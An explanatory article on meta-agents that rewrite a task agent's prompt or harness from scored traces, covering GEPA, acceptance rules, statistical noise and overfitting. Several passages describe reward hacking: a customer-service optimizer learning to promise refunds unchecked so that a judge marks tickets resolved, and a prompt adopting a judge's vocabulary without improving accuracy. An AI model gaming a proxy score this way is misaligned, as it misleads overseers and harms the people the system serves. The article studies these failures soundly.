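# Meta-agents that rewrite an agent's prompt in response to feedback: how the loops behave and what can go wrong

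## What is an agent that rewrites another agent's prompt?

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. By repeating that step, it can answer a question, write code or send a command to other software. An agent is a language model that works through a job in several steps, using tools like a search engine or a database. Most agents start every job from the same standing instructions, called the task prompt, which the model receives together with each new input.

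A meta-agent is a language model agent that rewrites the prompt of another agent, the task agent, to improve its performance. It reads traces (the full records of what the task agent wrote, which tools it used and what they returned) along with a score for each run. It then diagnoses the failures and writes a new prompt. The surrounding software tests that prompt, keeps or discards it, and starts the next round. After some rounds the task agent may behave quite differently, although nobody has retrained the model. Research papers often call the task agent the executor, target or student, and the meta-agent the optimizer or proposer.

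### How words change a model whose weights stay fixed

Training leaves a language model with billions of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns input text into output text. The prompt is part of the input. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, puts the relation in one line:

π_p(y | x) = q₀(y | p, x)

Here x is the new input, p the prompt, y a possible answer and q₀ the fixed model. The left side is the agent's behaviour, meaning the probability of each answer to each input. Changing p changes these probabilities but not q₀.

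Changing only the instruction can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested different instructions with Google's PaLM 2-L model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The model solved 34.0% of the problems with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step". It solved only 58.8% with a longer sentence that meant nearly the same thing but added that the aim was to be sure of the right answer. Another language model wrote the best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which reached 80.2%. PaLM 2-L is an old model, and the version tested had no special training in following instructions, so the spread is probably wider than it would be with today's models.

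Judging by the meaning of those sentences, a person would not expect a gap of 13 points between two of them. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) compares a language model to a computer that runs programs written in ordinary language but processes them in ways people may not find intuitive. On this view, an instruction's quality can be learned only by running it and measuring the results. Writing prompts by hand is therefore a matter of trial and error, and *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) likens it to setting a classifier's weights by hand.

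### What a meta-agent adds

A human prompt writer reads a few failed conversations, adds a sentence and tries again. A meta-agent does much the same, but it can read far more and keep testing for longer. In the most demanding setting studied in *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the meta-agent opened a median of 82 files per round before proposing a change.

Its prompts also tend to be more detailed than the ones people start with. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) worked with a system that answers questions by searching twice, using a summary of the first search's results to write the second query. The original prompt for the second step was a one-line instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary. The rewritten prompt was about a page long. It included a warning against merely paraphrasing the original question and advice to search for the broader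 subject implied by the summary. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the whole region, the model should search for the region.

People still choose the tasks, the score and the acceptance rule. Results on the search tasks guide the rewriting, and held-out tasks, if there are any, show whether the gains carry over to other tasks. The acceptance rule is the test a rewritten prompt must pass before it replaces the old one or joins a pool of candidates.

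### A customer-service agent

A small invented case will serve from here on. A shop runs a customer-service agent whose task prompt contains four instructions:

1. Answer the customer's question.
2. Check the order before promising a refund.
3. Cite the policy that applies.
4. Stay under 100 words.

The shop cannot afford to have staff grade thousands of conversations, so it uses a judge, a language model that grades the task agent's output. The judge reads each finished conversation and marks whether the ticket looks resolved. The meta-agent receives the traces and the marks, and its goal is to raise the share of resolved tickets.

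Only the first instruction is close to what the judge scores, because a ticket rarely looks resolved if the customer's question went unanswered. The other three are unscored requirements, meaning they are in the prompt but don't count towards the score. Checking the order can even lower the score. Suppose a customer reports a missing parcel, and the agent looks up the order, finds a signed delivery receipt and declines to give a refund. The customer leaves angry, and the judge marks the ticket unresolved. A meta-agent that reads ten such traces could reasonably conclude that the agent should promise refunds sooner. That change would raise the score, but the shop would be refunding customers for parcels that had arrived.

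The loop optimizes the proxy score, which is the share of tickets the judge marks as resolved. True quality is how well the agent does what the shop wanted, measured independently of the proxy score. Here it includes correct refunds, accurate policy citations and short replies. True quality is hard to observe in full, and even a careful staff audit would only approximate it.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people steer by it. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities broke down as soon as governments relied on them for control. The same can happen to a judge. While nobody optimizes against it, most tickets that look resolved are resolved. But an optimizer searches for whatever raises the score, and it can find ways to make tickets look resolved when they aren't. Reward hacking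 means raising the proxy score through its flaws while true quality stays flat or falls. Drift is a related but slower problem, in which the agent's behaviour moves a little further from what its designers intended in each of several rounds.

An imperfect score does not always cause this damage. Wahi gives the counterexample of a proxy that equals true quality plus a constant. A judge that adds five points to every conversation scores them all wrongly but still ranks them correctly, so choosing by its ranking does no harm. The damage depends on whether the judge's errors favour behaviour that the loop can reach, as they did in a production system Wahi describes. One prompt revision there raised the judge's approval of the agent's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change.

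### Training, selection and self-correction

Prompt rewriting is easy to confuse with several other methods that also use a score to improve a language model's answers.

The most familiar alternative to rewriting the prompt is training the model's weights. The shop could fine-tune its model on good conversations, or use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Like a rewritten prompt, the change persists. But many of the strongest models are available only as online services that give customers no access to the weights (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to prompts, memory and tools as typically faster and easier to reverse, and changes to weights as slower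 but more stable. If the shop dislikes its new prompt, it can restore the previous version. Its staff can also read the refund policy in a prompt, which they couldn't do with a list of weights. It is less certain how much reading the prompt helps, since a small change in wording can affect behaviour in ways the words don't suggest.

The shop could also leave both weights and prompt alone, generate 16 replies to each ticket and send the one the judge scores highest, a method called best-of-n selection. The unmodified agent could have produced any of the replies sent, and it stays the same from one ticket to the next. Selection can also shift behaviour only by a limited amount. Wahi cites a proof that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n between the selected replies and the agent's usual ones,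 or about 1.8 for 16 replies. A limit on the length of a prompt gives no comparable guarantee. One added line telling the agent to issue refunds before asking questions could change how it handles every complaint, while a page of additions might do almost nothing. Selection is still vulnerable to a bad judge, because the shop sends whichever of the 16 replies scores highest, even if the judge has overrated it.

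Self-correction within one conversation looks most like the loop, since a language model reads criticism and rewrites a text, but it rewrites the answer rather than the prompt. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes instance optimization, which improves the solution to one query, from prompt optimization, which looks for a prompt that works across many queries, including new ones. *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) used both in sequence on four benchmarks where a model writes database queries or Python functions. Rewriting the shared prompt raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by 7.6 points. Revising each program separately, with the prompt fixed, added another 2.0 points.

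Lu and colleagues kept the two stages apart because when a system writes lessons from individual cases into shared instructions, an unreliable or overly specific lesson also guides later cases. A customer-service agent that misreads a complaint while revising its reply gives one customer a bad reply, but if the meta-agent misreads the same complaint and writes its mistake into the task prompt, the mistake affects every later customer with a similar complaint until someone removes it.

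### A short history

Ren and colleagues, whose co-authors include Jürgen Schmidhuber, trace concrete algorithms for self-improvement to Schmidhuber's 1987 work, in which the learning procedure itself could change. The loops that rewrite prompts began more modestly, and in most of them the meta-agent's own instructions stay fixed.

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues gave a language model a few examples of inputs and correct outputs and asked it to guess the instruction that connected them. Their system, Automatic Prompt Engineer, generated many candidate instructions, scored each one and kept the best. On 24 simple language tasks, the best instructions matched or beat ones written by people. The system did not identify why an instruction had failed, and repeating the search around the best candidates improved the results only slightly.

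Written criticism arrived in 2023, when Pryzant, Iter and colleagues published *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. Their method ran a prompt on a batch of examples, showed a language model the errors and asked it to describe what was wrong with the prompt. In a second request, it asked for an edit that fixed the problem. They called the criticism a "gradient", after the quantity that determines which way training adjusts each weight. The same year, Yang and colleagues published a method that used no criticism. Their optimizer model received a list of earlier prompts with their accuracies, in ascending order of accuracy, plus a few example tasks, and proposed prompts that might score higher.

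DSPy, by Khattab and colleagues, made prompt writing a step in software development. A programmer declares what each part of a system takes in and puts out and supplies a metric, and a compiler finds the prompts. The 2023 version mostly searched for good worked examples to place in the prompt and did little rewriting of instructions. TextGrad, in 2024, extended the criticism idea to systems with many parts. A model first explains how an answer should change, then how the prompt should change to produce that improvement. In one example, TextGrad added instructions to a prompt for reasoning questions, telling the model to list each item with its quantity and double-check the total, and accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

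The comparison to gradient descent has held up less well than the methods themselves. Melcer and colleagues gave these optimizers deliberately wrong answer keys, which should ruin anything that works like gradient descent. On three reasoning benchmarks, they found no significant loss of accuracy compared with correct keys. They favor the explanation that these loops mostly fix general habits, such as answer format or reasoning before replying, and seldom learn from the content of a particular question. Some of their comparisons used only five runs per condition and could have missed moderate effects, but the results are still a reason to treat "gradient" as a figure of speech.

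Most later work uses two systems from 2025, GEPA and ACE, as reference points. GEPA analyzes full traces and keeps a varied pool of prompts. Agrawal and colleagues reported that it beat a common reinforcement learning method by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer runs of the task agent. ACE, introduced in *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), treats the prompt as a growing collection of separate entries and edits them one at a time.

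In 2026 researchers shifted their attention from prompts to whole harnesses. A harness is everything in an agent except the model's weights: prompts, tools, memory, checks and control code. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the layer that turns a model with no memory of its own into an agent that can do long jobs. Lee and colleagues built a meta-agent that edits the harness as program code and can read the code, scores and traces of every earlier attempt. A single evaluation in their study could produce 10 million tokens (word fragments) of diagnostic material, compared with at most about 30,000 per step in the earlier methods they surveyed. They think the approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved sharply.

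A harness can fix some of the same problems as a prompt, so a gain from a harness search is little evidence of how much changing the prompt text alone would have helped. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, optimized the harness of a two-search question-answering system modelled on the one from the GEPA work. For one question about a film's producer, the original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the necessary page in 128 attempts. After the meta-agent rewrote the code that builds queries, the system found the page in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122. GEPA had addressed the same weakness by adding a sentence to the prompt.

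## What happens in one round of rewriting?

Loops that rewrite prompts differ mainly in how much the meta-agent reads, how much it may change and how strict the acceptance rule is. GEPA is the most useful example to follow in detail because much of the later work uses it as a reference point.

### GEPA step by step

The user supplies a starting prompt, a set of tasks, a scoring function and a budget, counted in runs of the task agent. Agrawal and colleagues divide the tasks into a feedback set, which the meta-agent learns from, and a validation set, which serves only to compare prompts. Results on both sets steer the search, so neither counts as held-out. At first the pool of candidates contains only the starting prompt. Each round then goes like this:

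1. Pick one prompt from the pool as the parent.
2. Run the task agent with the parent prompt on a small random batch from the feedback set. Agrawal and colleagues used three tasks.
3. Show the meta-agent the parent prompt together with the input, trace and score of each run. The scoring function can add text, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents the agent failed to find.
4. Have the meta-agent write a complete new prompt.
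5. Run the task agent with the new prompt on the same batch, and discard the prompt unless its average score is higher.
6. Add a successful prompt to the pool and run it on the whole validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. If a system has several prompts, each round rewrites one of them in turn.

The meta-agent's short instructions tell it to work out what the task is, put any "niche and domain specific factual information" into the new prompt, and include any strategy that seems to generalize. These instructions probably explain why GEPA's prompts grow from one line to a page.

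Step 6 uses most of the budget. GEPA needed between 79 and 737 runs on the feedback set to reach its best prompts, out of total budgets of roughly 1,800 to 7,100 runs. The meta-agent runs only once per round, so it can be a much more expensive model than the task agent. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) used a small open model as the task agent and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus as meta-agents.

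Most rewrites fail. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) describes four runs of a different optimizer, which accepted 11 of 62 candidates. In one run, the starting prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", and the task was to answer questions from ten paragraphs of text. The first accepted rewrite instructed the task agent to copy the shortest possible answer from the text, and explained that an automatic scorer would compare the reply with a short correct answer and that extra words would lower the score. The score rose only from 46.9% to 48.6%, but two more accepted rewrites raised it to 71.4%.

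### One round at the shop

Suppose the customer-service agent starts with its original prompt, A, and GEPA draws three tickets. The first customer asks about a late parcel, and the agent finds the tracking number. The second asks whether worn shoes can be returned, and the agent quotes the returns policy without saying yes or no. The third reports a missing parcel, and the agent refuses a refund because someone signed for the delivery. The judge marks only the first ticket as resolved.

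The meta-agent reads the three traces and writes prompt B, which has two new rules: the agent must answer yes or no in the first sentence, and it must offer a refund as soon as a customer reports a missing parcel. B scores three out of three on the same tickets and enters the pool. The first rule is a real improvement, but the second costs the shop money. GEPA accepts or rejects the prompt as a whole, so it keeps both rules.

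A later round picks A again, draws some warranty tickets and produces prompt C. The pool now looks like this on five validation tickets:

| Ticket | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | resolved | resolved | no |
| Discount code | resolved | resolved | no |
| Worn shoes | no | resolved | no |
| Missing parcel | no | resolved | no |
| Warranty | no | no | resolved |

C has the lowest average in the pool. It got in because it beat its parent on its own small batch, and GEPA doesn't require a good validation score to admit a prompt.

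GEPA chooses the next parent by Pareto selection. It finds the best score on each ticket and keeps the prompts that achieve it. It then drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every ticket. Here it drops A, because B does at least as well throughout. B leads on four tickets and C on one, so GEPA picks B with 80% probability and C with 20%.

A loop that always picked the prompt with the highest average would rewrite B every time. If B were hard to improve, the loop could use its whole budget on failed rewrites of B and never return to C, the one prompt that handles warranties. Agrawal and colleagues show a search that got stuck this way after a single improvement. Under Pareto selection, C still gets some rounds, and one of its descendants may also come to handle yes-or-no answers and overtake B.

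They compared the rules on four tasks with a small model, Qwen3 8B. Pareto selection raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, while always rewriting the current best prompt raised it by 6.1. Keeping the four prompts with the highest averages gained only 5.1 points, so a pool helps little if its prompts all succeed on the same tasks. On a benchmark of precise formatting instructions, always rewriting the best prompt left the score 6 points below that of the starting prompt.

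### What the meta-agent reads

If the shop's meta-agent received only a score of "one out of three", it would have to guess what went wrong. Full traces show it that the agent quoted the policy without answering the question.

The loop in *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) is built around this kind of detail. Its meta-agent, the Feedback-Agent, receives the task agent's source code, its performance figures and the full trace of every run. It then writes a report on what to change and produces the next version of the agent. On a test of classifying Chinese criminal cases, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% before the system used its other option, training the model's weights. But the Feedback-Agent rewrites the whole harness, and much of its work on this test was building and tuning a conventional text classifier, so the result provides little evidence about changes to prompt text.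 The paper also did not test the same loop with less feedback.

Lee and colleagues did run such a test, also on harness code and text classification. With scores and code but no traces, the median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding summaries written by a language model raised the median only to 34.9%, while access to the full traces raised it to 50.0%. Lee and colleagues think the summaries left out details needed for diagnosis.

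A record of earlier rounds also helps. In one of Lee and colleagues' searches, on command-line tasks, the first two candidates each combined a structural fix with a change to the prompt, and both scored worse than before. The prompt change was common to both, so the meta-agent tested the structural fixes without it. Someone at the shop could separate B's two new rules in the same way. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives its meta-agent summaries of past proposals and their effects so that it doesn't keep trying the same failed fix.

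Richer feedback and more rounds sometimes add little. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) studied the short descriptions that a model reads when choosing a tool. The gain varied by no more than 0.1% whether the meta-agent saw wrongly chosen tools, missed tools or both. One rewrite based on all the available errors gained 4.45%, compared with 4.65% for up to ten rounds and 5.07% for up to thirty. The cause of a wrong tool choice is mostly clear from the choice itself, whereas the cause of a failure in a long job may lie many steps before the end. This is probably why traces made a much bigger difference in Lee and colleagues' study.

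### How much it may change

GEPA's meta-agent returns a whole new prompt and may drop anything in the old one. For example, it could delete the shop's instruction to cite the policy while adding a rule about shoes. The alternative is to limit each round to a few edits.

*SkillOpt* (2026) applies such a limit to skill documents, which are longer written procedures that an agent follows. Its meta-agent ranks the proposed edits by expected usefulness and applies only the top few. The limit starts high and shrinks over the run, much as the step size does in ordinary model training. The rationale is that rewriting without a limit can erase useful rules, add contradictory ones or overreact to one failure.

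*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) sets a similar limit on harness code, starting at 500 added lines per round and falling to 100. In early runs without a limit, the harness accumulated code that worked only for individual tasks, and the meta-agent was still making large changes in the last rounds. Those runs were exploratory, so they are weak evidence that the limit itself fixes these problems.

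A limit on edits can also restrict changes to the prompt less than expected. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a single edit can replace a large block of text, and many small edits can eventually add a lot of information to the prompt. The paper recommends recording at least the prompt's total length, the examples added, the cumulative change and any reuse of material from the evaluation.

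### OpenAI's cookbook loop

Practitioners often start with something simpler than GEPA. One example is *Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI made with the consulting firm Bain and published in its "cookbook" of coding guides. The task agent summarizes sections of a drug company's regulatory documents. Four graders score each summary. The first checks for the exact chemical names, the second checks that the length is near 100 words, the third measures similarity to the source text, and the fourth is a judge. If the summary fails, a meta-agent receives the prompt, the section, the summary and the graders' feedback, and writes a new prompt.

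The guide describes a loop that continues until the score passes a target, such as 0.8. If the loop reaches a maximum number of attempts first, such as 10, it stops and alerts the engineers. The sample code is looser, accepting a summary if three of the four graders pass it or if the average score is at least 0.85. It allows three attempts per section, and if all three fail, it keeps the latest prompt and moves on.

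The code never compares a new prompt with the old one before using it. In the printed run, the starting prompt scored 0.805 on the first section and failed. The first rewrite scored 0.720 and also failed. The second averaged 0.762, still below the starting prompt's score, but passed because enough individual graders passed it. The final prompt averaged 0.802 over the three sections on which the loop tried it. This is no evidence of improvement, since the starting prompt scored 0.805 on a different section.

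That final prompt is for a summarizer, but it includes the words "Do NOT paraphrase, summarize, interpret". This isn't part of the graders' criteria, and the length grader would penalize a full copy of a long section. The wording probably comes from the meta-agent's own instructions, which require prompts that preserve all explicit information "without paraphrasing or omission". A fixed instruction to the meta-agent can therefore push the prompt in the same direction round after round, regardless of the scores.

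Kwatra and colleagues call the example simplified and advise adding safeguards and human approval in production. They keep every version of the prompt so engineers can go back to an earlier one. They also warn that working section by section risks overfitting to the latest complaint. Their guide includes a GEPA version with separate training and validation sets, but in the published code the validation sections are the first tenth of the training set.

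### How often a useless rewrite wins

Suppose the old and new prompts both have a true resolution rate of 60%, and the loop runs each on ten tickets. If the runs are independent, chance alone gives the prompts different scores about 82% of the time. The new prompt scores higher in half of those cases, or about 41% of the time. If the loop also accepts ties, it adopts the new prompt about 59% of the time.

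The same calculation for other cases gives the chance that the new prompt scores strictly higher than an old one with a true rate of 60%:

| New prompt's true rate | 3 tasks | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 7% |
| 60% | 34% | 41% | 47% |
| 70% | 44% | 60% | 92% |

With three tasks, as in GEPA's first test, a prompt that is ten points worse passes a quarter of the time, and one that is ten points better fails more often than it passes. Larger batches separate good prompts from bad ones much more reliably. But they don't filter out rewrites that leave performance unchanged, because ties become rarer and the chance of a win approaches one half.

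Real loops can be less noisy than this. GEPA runs both prompts on the same tasks, and if the agent always solves some tickets and always fails others, luck affects only the rest. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) ran unchanged prompts twice. On 42 tasks about following precise instructions, one result changed. On 30 competition maths problems, the same prompt solved four the first time and three the second. One changed result makes little difference across 42 tasks, but it can decide the round in a batch of three.

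GEPA uses the small batch to filter rewrites with little compute, then chooses the final prompt using the larger validation set. In the GEPA run in OpenAI's guide, a rewrite entered the pool with a score of 0.6592 against 0.6565. It then scored lower than an existing prompt on every validation section, so it could not be chosen as the final prompt or become a parent. A loop that puts each accepted prompt straight into service skips this second check. If the shop tried 20 useless rewrites on ten tickets each, it would install about eight of them.

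One remedy is to require a larger gain, such as three more resolved tickets out of ten instead of one. This cuts the acceptance rate for useless rewrites from 41% to 13%, but it also rejects about three-quarters of the rewrites that are truly ten points better. In tests on game-playing agents, *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) also found that too high a threshold could stifle the search.

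Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, work out how large the margin must be for a guarantee. With n fresh tasks, the measured difference between two prompts lies within

ν = √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

of the true difference, except with probability δ. If the required gain is larger than ν, an accepted prompt is better than the old one with at least that confidence. At 95% confidence, ν shrinks to ten points only at about 740 tasks. The formula covers the worst case, and a paired test often needs fewer, but ten tickets are far too few for any such guarantee.

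*SAGE* (Wang, Xia et al., 2026) uses a paired test to decide whether to accept a new version of a skill document. The test ignores tasks on which both versions get the same result and counts the new version's wins and losses on the rest. Eight wins and no losses are enough to accept it, but five wins and three losses are not, since a fair coin gives five or more heads in eight tosses 36% of the time. Counting losses also reveals damage that an average hides. Under the usual rule of keeping any edit that raises the average, accepted edits broke 2.5% to 42.8% of the tasks the agent had already solved, depending on the benchmark and model. The paired test with a cap on such losses gave the highest final score in all 20 combinations tested.

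The shop might instead set a limit for each type of ticket, such as a loss of no more than three points. If the loop always compares the new prompt with the current one, ten accepted rewrites can take 30 points off warranty questions without breaking the rule. Hamm and Zhang recommend comparing each category with its starting level or with the best level it has reached. They tested this in a prompt-editing loop on reasoning puzzles. Without any limit per category, 13 of 30 runs lost ground in some category at some point while the average rose, and the loss was never visible in the final prompt. With either of the recommended comparisons, none of the 30 runs lost ground in this way.

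## Do the gains hold on tasks the loop has not seen?

A loop overfits when its prompts raise the score on the search tasks but not on new tasks of the same kind. For example, the shop's new prompt might resolve more tickets in the validation set but no more of next month's tickets than the old prompt would. Studies of prompt text have often found real gains on held-out tasks, though usually smaller than the loop's own measurements suggested. Results for whole harnesses have been worse. In two critical studies from 2026, much of the improvement came from extra computation or from shortcuts in the benchmark, and some of it did not carry over to new tasks.

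### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues used held-out tasks to compare GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it beat on average. With Qwen3 8B as the task agent, the test scores were:

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need two searches) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
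| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench (maths) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs of the task agent on each benchmark, more than three times GEPA's largest budget. GEPA's average lead of about six points comes almost entirely from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the agent has to find documents before it can answer. On HotpotQA, the second search started from the one-line instruction described earlier, which had a lot of room for improvement. GRPO scored six points higher than GEPA on competition maths, and neither method changed the IFBench score by as much as two points. GRPO trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA) in this comparison, but training all the weights gave a similar result.

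GEPA's prompts also worked for a different model. Prompts developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 mini itself. Most of the useful advice therefore seems to have been about the tasks rather than the quirks of one model.

Gains were also larger from a weak starting point in another setting. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, rewriting the prompt raised one agent's mean success on five game tasks from 65.5% to 79.2%. On the hardest task, success rose from 8.3% to as much as 72.5%, though this was the best of several configurations, so it probably overstates the gain a little.

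### A deep-research agent on 500 new tasks

Test tasks often cover the same subjects as the search tasks, so a prompt can gain from facts it picked up during the search. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, prevented this by splitting their tasks so that no topic appeared in more than one set. Their agent answers questions with short cited reports, drawing on a fixed collection of news articles. GEPA rewrote the prompts for the part of the agent that plans the work and the part that searches. It used 24 tasks for feedback and 24 for validation, leaving 500 for testing.

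The reward runs from 0 to 1. A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct one gets a weighted average of four checks: whether the cited pages exist, whether they are relevant to the claim, whether they support it, and whether the citations are properly numbered. Language models judge relevance and support.

On the 500 test tasks, the reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.051 to 0.107). The new prompts did better on 287 tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66. Two more optimization runs with different random seeds gained 0.130 and 0.112, so the first gain was not just luck. The useful rules were ordinary good practice: put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, check that the page supports it, and cite only pages in the collection. Putting the answer first also caused some of the worst losses, because the agent sometimes committed to a wrong answer where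 the old prompt had led it to hedge.

Lumer and colleagues argue that a person could get most of this gain without a search. They removed the memorized facts from the winning prompt, kept the general rules, and recovered 57% of the gain on 100 test tasks. But the search produced those rules, so the experiment is weak evidence that a person would have found them unaided. With only 100 tasks, the gain from the rules alone could also be due to chance.

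The form of the feedback mattered more than its precision. The held-out score rose by 0.075 when the meta-agent received comments on each check, but fell by 0.021 when it received one overall number instead. Each figure averages only two runs, but the result fits Lee and colleagues' finding that full traces work better than scores alone. Averaging three rounds of judging did not improve the held-out gain.

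The test covered new topics but used the same judges as the search, so a prompt overfitted to their scoring would still do well. Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 test tasks with a judge from a different company and found a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same tasks. The gain held up under the new judge, but 12 tasks is a very small sample.

### Why the winning prompt looks better than it is

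In the first of these runs, the gain on the 24 validation tasks was 0.202, more than two and a half times the gain on the test tasks. Memorization probably doesn't explain the larger validation gain, although nearly half of the winning prompt, by word count, was a list of training questions with their answers. The validation topics were different from the training topics, so the list is unlikely to have helped with validation. Even when Lumer and colleagues ran the agent on the listed questions, the new prompt raised the score by only 0.090, and the agent got no more answers right than before.

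The likelier cause is the act of picking a winner. Suppose the shop has ten prompts that all truly resolve 60% of tickets, and it scores each one independently on 50 tickets. Chance spreads the scores around 60% with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 6.9 points.

The highest of ten independent scores is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt will therefore score about 70.7%, almost 11 points above its true performance, even though no prompt has memorized anything. Those extra points come from chance and won't carry over to new tickets. With 500 tickets per prompt, the expected overestimate falls to about 3.4 points.

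Luck of this kind could largely explain why the winning prompt's lead shrank on the test in the deep-research study. Its lead over the starting prompt fell from 0.202 on validation (0.874 against 0.672) to 0.079 on the test (0.781 against 0.702). Of that 0.123 drop, 0.093 came from the winner scoring lower on the test and 0.030 from the starting prompt scoring higher. If the seven candidates had been equally good, with the same spread of scores from task to task, the top scorer would have looked about 0.08 better on validation than it was. Lumer and colleagues did not repeat the search with a larger validation set, which would have tested this explanation directly.

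In a real loop the exaggeration is often smaller, because similar prompts succeed and fail on many of the same tasks. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, allow for this with a rough formula:

expected exaggeration ≈ σ √(2 ln k / n)

Here k is the number of candidates, n is the number of validation tasks, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between a candidate's score and the starting prompt's score on the same task. The formula gives too high a value when k is small. With ten candidates, its factor is 2.15, while the exact factor is 1.54.

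Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA and SkillOpt on two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. GEPA raised accuracy on 250 held-out maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen. On HotpotQA it helped neither model, and with Qwen it returned the starting prompt unchanged. Their version of HotpotQA was much easier than the one in the original GEPA study, which may explain why the results differ. They gave the model ten paragraphs that included the ones it needed, so it did not have to search, and a one-line prompt already scored above 80.

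SkillOpt did worse on the same questions. With Qwen, it accepted one edit that raised the selection score by 15.6 points but lowered the held-out score by 3.2. An unusually low starting score may explain part of the gain, since the starting document scored 62.0 on the selection tasks while the plain prompt scored 82.2 on the held-out ones. With DeepSeek, an edit raised the selection score by 0.8 points but lowered the held-out score by 6.2. The edit added an instruction to include qualifiers attached to the answer, and the longer answers matched the reference answers less well.

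Optimization can leave a prompt worse than it was at the start. In *MAGE* (2026), the starting prompt scored 62.4%, while GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% after optimization on 30 examples. Choosing a prompt that had scored well by luck could explain a lack of improvement, but not a drop this large, which *MAGE* attributes to overfitting. A meta-agent can sometimes detect the problem itself. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), a meta-agent working on competition maths recorded that subject-specific additions helped in training but hurt in validation, and it spent the rest of the run simplifying the prompt.

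### A better harness, or just more attempts?

Loops also use a lot of computation, and an agent that gets several attempts at a task will usually score higher without any rewriting. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two uses of computation on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line jobs. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Apart from direct sampling, which makes a single attempt, every method had a budget of five attempts per task:

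- **Parallel sampling** makes independent attempts and submits one.
- **Sequential refinement** has the agent revise its previous attempt.
- **Harness evolution** rewrites one harness shared by all the tasks.
- **Harness scaling** rewrites a separate harness for each task.

In one version of the experiment, the agent had to judge its own work. In the other, it had unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a job succeeded. The average percentages of tasks solved were:

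| Method | Without unit tests | With unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 |

Without unit tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than leaving the harness alone. GPT-5.4 suffered most, falling from 75.3% to 69.7%.

With unit tests, the gap between harness evolution (69.7%) and parallel sampling (82.0%) comes largely from how they were scored. Parallel sampling used the tests to pick out a successful attempt, so it got credit whenever any of its five attempts passed. The figure for harness evolution is the success rate of single attempts. If a task counts as solved when any of five attempts passes, harness evolution reaches 79.0%, still slightly behind parallel sampling, and sequential refinement reaches 87.1%. The shop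 could not use parallel sampling this way, because a customer's ticket arrives without a test that identifies the right reply.

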